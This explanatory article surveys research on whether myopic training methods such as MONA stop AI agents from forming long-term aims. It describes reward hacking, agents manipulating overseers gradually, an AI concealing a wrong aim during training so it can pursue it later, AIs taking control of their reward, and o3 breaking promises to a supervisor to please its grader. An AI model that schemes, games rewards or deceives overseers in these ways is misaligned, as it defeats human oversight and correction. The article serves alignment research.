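### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, so its protection depends largely on how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous and easier to catch, because one action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the check and leaves it in a situation that people still understand. This argument weakens as steps get longer. If one step is a day's work on a computer, an agent could complete a whole plan within that step, and training would reward the plan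 as a single action.

Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent cannot cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people cannot reverse. For a research agent, this might mean rating its approach after an hour instead of judging its results after a day. Better oversight would allow longer steps. For a very capable agent, the safe step may be short, though nobody knows how short it must be. Lindner also observes that training a chat assistant on ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, with one reply as the step.

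In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward, and ordinary training would score higher on whatever measure developers used. They expected this to change as agents learned strategies that people could not evaluate. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

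### Who has to see ahead?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-horizon training moves the hardest part of the problem from the agent to its overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. For example, if an agent sends an email, the designer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, whereas under MONA the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

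The second part of the objection is that an overseer who forecasts well enough to train a highly capable agent may also forecast the results of manipulation. Filan retells Ngo's example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book, which contains propaganda for AI. If the overseer finds the imagined book persuasive, or simply predicts that it will sell, the first paragraph earns approval and training reinforces the plan. Lindner answers that such a policy might be optimal under MONA, but training would be much less likely to find it. The agent would have to begin the manipulation before being rewarded for it, and the early steps would have to look good for other reasons. Filan was not fully persuaded, since manipulation that grows gradually could earn slightly more approval at each stage.

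Rohin Shah, a co-author of *MONA*, accepts that the burden on people is a handicap when they can specify the reward correctly. But Shah replies that someone has to predict the long-term effects in any case, because training cannot wait a hundred years to find out whether an action was good. If the agent makes the prediction, it will choose actions that lead to high reward, and people may not consider those actions good. Shah also argues that errors in approval do less harm than errors in reward. A small mistake in a reward can make an extreme long-term plan worthwhile, whereas a mistaken approval usually reinforces one bad action, which the overseer can avoid approving next time.

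The overseer can make its forecast with more time than the agent has, or with help from other models that argue for and against an action. Shah would also let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, which catches simple errors such as a click on the wrong link and reveals little about later rewards. This help may let an overseer guide an agent through long tasks, but the experiments have barely tested this. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and judging the first step required very little foresight.

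## Does short-horizon training produce an agent without long-term aims?

Short-horizon methods such as MONA limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, but they don't directly control what the trained agent aims for. Developers who use a short horizon as a safeguard may hope that myopic training, in which the reward for an action covers only the near future, produces myopic cognition, in which the trained system's own aims concern only the near future. Such a system would gain nothing by misleading people now in order to act freely later.

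*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why an agent trained over a short horizon might still develop long-term aims. Suppose a developer trains an agent to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The agent could learn that aim, or it could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. If both aims lead to the same actions during the ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the shorter-term one. The aims conflict if the agent can also invest three coins and get 20 back the next day. An agent that invests earns less reward within the ten minutes, so training discourages investing. Short-horizon training therefore works against a long-term aim only when the agent gives up reward during the episode to pursue it.

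Carlsmith compares short-horizon training to natural selection, which has run for only a few billion years, yet it produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now. The comparison shows that a process with a limited horizon can produce far-sighted aims, but not how often machine learning does so.

### The horizon that training enforces

Training may also reward planning further ahead than the designer realises. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation, from the incentivised episode, the period over which an action's consequences can affect updates to the agent. If training lasts six months, the incentivised episode can't be longer than that, but it can be much longer than one conversation. For example, language models are trained to predict the next token, but their usual design lets training also reward computations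 that help to predict later tokens.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated such a mismatch in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round, which it can't observe. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1.

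| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But at γ = 0, only the current round counts, and defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the agent did before. Krueger and colleagues trained agents at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

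The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T rounds, it ranks the agents by their reward in the last round, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their learning rates. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but the agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large enough and T was small enough.

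Selection favours cooperators because an agent's past actions affect its later rewards. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 per round, while agents that keep cooperating earn 0. Selection can favour cooperators even at T = 1, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. To test the effect of a longer horizon on its own, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that maximised the total reward over T rounds. With this loop, the agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

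Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a Q-learning agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most of its defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent's value estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07 and it cooperated most of the time. This required starting the agent with an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and with its previous action set to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

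Context swapping largely removed the effect. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another agent gets the benefit of cooperating. With swapping, none of the 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Under population-based training, cooperation fell close to the level without an outer loop, but populations of ten with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

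The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also increased these changes, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce them. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the copies of the service had become too different for swapping to work.

The cooperating REINFORCE agents had no long-term aims in any meaningful sense, since each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. But the experiment shows that selection around an agent can favour far-sighted behaviour even at γ = 0. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 forum post that collects reasons why short-horizon training might fail, notes that engineers also select across episodes when they compare training runs and keep the best settings. Engineers choose among far fewer candidates,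 so the effect may be too weak to matter.

### Rewards that contain a forecast

Long-term planning can also increase an agent's reward when the reward depends on a forecast. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a coding agent that adds one feature to a product per episode. A person scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent that forecasts user growth and picks features accordingly earns high scores, so training reinforces long-term planning even though every reward arrives immediately.

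The argument comes from Richard Ngo, who also put it in mathematical form. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. An agent trained at γ = 0 on this approval has the same best policy as an ordinary agent with discount factor γ and the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the overseer gives saving an approval of 9, because saving makes a reward of 10 available at the next step. Spending gets an approval of 5 and ends the episode. The equivalent ordinary reward for saving is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, followed by the reward of 10. A myopic agent trained on approval and a non-myopic agent trained on the equivalent rewards should both save, and both can benefit from working out what saving leads to. Ngo concludes that myopic training does not inherently prevent dangerous long-term planning.

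The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can tamper with the feedback. Ngo accepts this but doubts that an agent would find a way to alter its training code by accident, and thinks an agent that altered it deliberately would already have dangerous intentions. His argument is more convincing for altering code than for weakening a check, since the agents in the MONA coding experiment came across trivial tests during ordinary exploration.

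Rohin Shah, who defends myopic training, agrees that it is unlikely to produce myopic cognition. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that imitation could avoid the problem Ngo raised. If training scores an agent only by how closely its answer matches the overseer's own, the agent gains nothing from an answer that manipulates the overseer. Ngo considers this reasonable but doubts that this kind of imitation could compete with other training methods.

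A system can also plan for long-term results without wanting them. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, with help from an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI gets the most reward by suggesting steps that really work. It plans a year ahead but does not care how the year turns out. If the person is easy to fool, the AI may suggest plans that only look good. Those plans could do harm, but the AI would have no reason to design them to increase its own power later.

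### Imitation, simplicity and concealment

Language models learn from text by people who have long-term aims. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* suggests that a model asked how Elon Musk would run a business might simulate his long-term ambitions too, and that a model trained on short tasks might start acting as a far-sighted character. This matters only if the character lasts beyond a single answer and guides what the model does. *Open Problems with Myopia*, another forum post, points out that a short-sighted imitator would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. But an accurate imitation of a far-sighted person would still include that person's plans.

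Short-horizon training might also produce long-term aims because they are simpler. Suppose developers reward an AI at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler aim than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today" because it needs no end time. This argument assumes that training favours simpler aims and that what is simple in English is also simple inside a neural network. It also requires that the long-term aim rarely reduce the day's collection, since training would otherwise work against it.

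A system that understands its training could avoid that loss of reward by hiding its aim. Suppose the stamp collector has come to want only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it passes up other colours and earns less reward. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training doesn't change its aim and it can pursue blue stamps later. The far-sighted version earns more reward, so training could reinforce its longer horizon. *Non-myopia stories* attributes this argument to Hubinger.

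The argument holds only if the system already has the wrong aim, knows that it is in training, understands how training would change it, and expects a later chance to act. It must also be easier for training to lengthen the system's horizon than to correct its aim. Carlsmith doubts that concealment is always the obvious strategy, even for a system that has long-term aims and understands its situation.

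### Acting for the future while caring only about the present

*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes agents that care only about the present but still act as if they cared about the future. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from it in the next episode. A short-sighted agent could still refrain if it believed that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It would then expect −9 from pressing, because its predecessor would have pressed too, and 0 from refraining.

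In another version, pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss exceeds the reward of 1, so it doesn't press.

Training at γ = 0 should discourage this reasoning in the first example, because pressing earns 1 more in the current episode whatever the previous agent did. Krueger and colleagues' plain REINFORCE agents learned to defect for the same reason. The reasoning is more likely to persist if the agent rarely faces such choices in training, or first faces them afterwards.

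In the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, one commenter ranked simplicity as the most likely route to long-term aims, followed by outer loops and then deals of this kind. The post's author found this order reasonable. The ranking is a judgement, because the experiments they discussed had tested only the effect of outer loops.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models have mostly measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue its grader's approval, which is a narrower question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and a second copy on invented documents implying that it rewards honesty. Each copy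 then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

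These results do not show that o3 had aims beyond the episode. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a means to something later, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish the two. The difference matters for safety. Carlsmith points out that if an AI could not take control of its reward until at least six months had passed, and it sought only the reward from a shorter episode, it would have no reason to work towards taking control. An AI with longer-term aims might start preparing at once.

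*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) found that when a model already had an aim extending beyond the episode, behaviour serving that aim grew stronger under rewards limited to the episode. Control models without the aim mostly did not show this. The result is evidence that an existing aim can survive short-horizon training, but it does not establish that such training creates one.

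Training on tasks that need foresight can also leave a model short-sighted. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must give up some early reward to find the best one. The models performed well even on problems six times longer than those in training, but they settled too readily on whatever looked best so far. The paper attributes this to useful exploration being rare in the training data and hard to assign credit for. This result concerns skill at a task more than aims, but it suggests that training on longer tasks does not automatically make an agent more far-sighted.

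It is still mainly a matter of argument whether longer training episodes make aims beyond the episode more likely. Carlsmith thinks they do, and that short episodes designed to encourage long-term optimisation have a similar effect. An agent that has learned to pursue results a month away may pursue later ones too. But a month-long episode gives no more direct reward for caring about the next century than a ten-minute one.

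A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with different episode lengths, then offer each copy a chance to give up reward now for a gain after the episode ends. None of these studies made that comparison. Accepting the offer would be evidence of a longer horizon, but a refusal would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith notes that an AI with hidden long-term aims may keep behaving well in a test because it expects to gain more by waiting. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal, so behaviour alone cannot prove how far ahead a system's aims reach.
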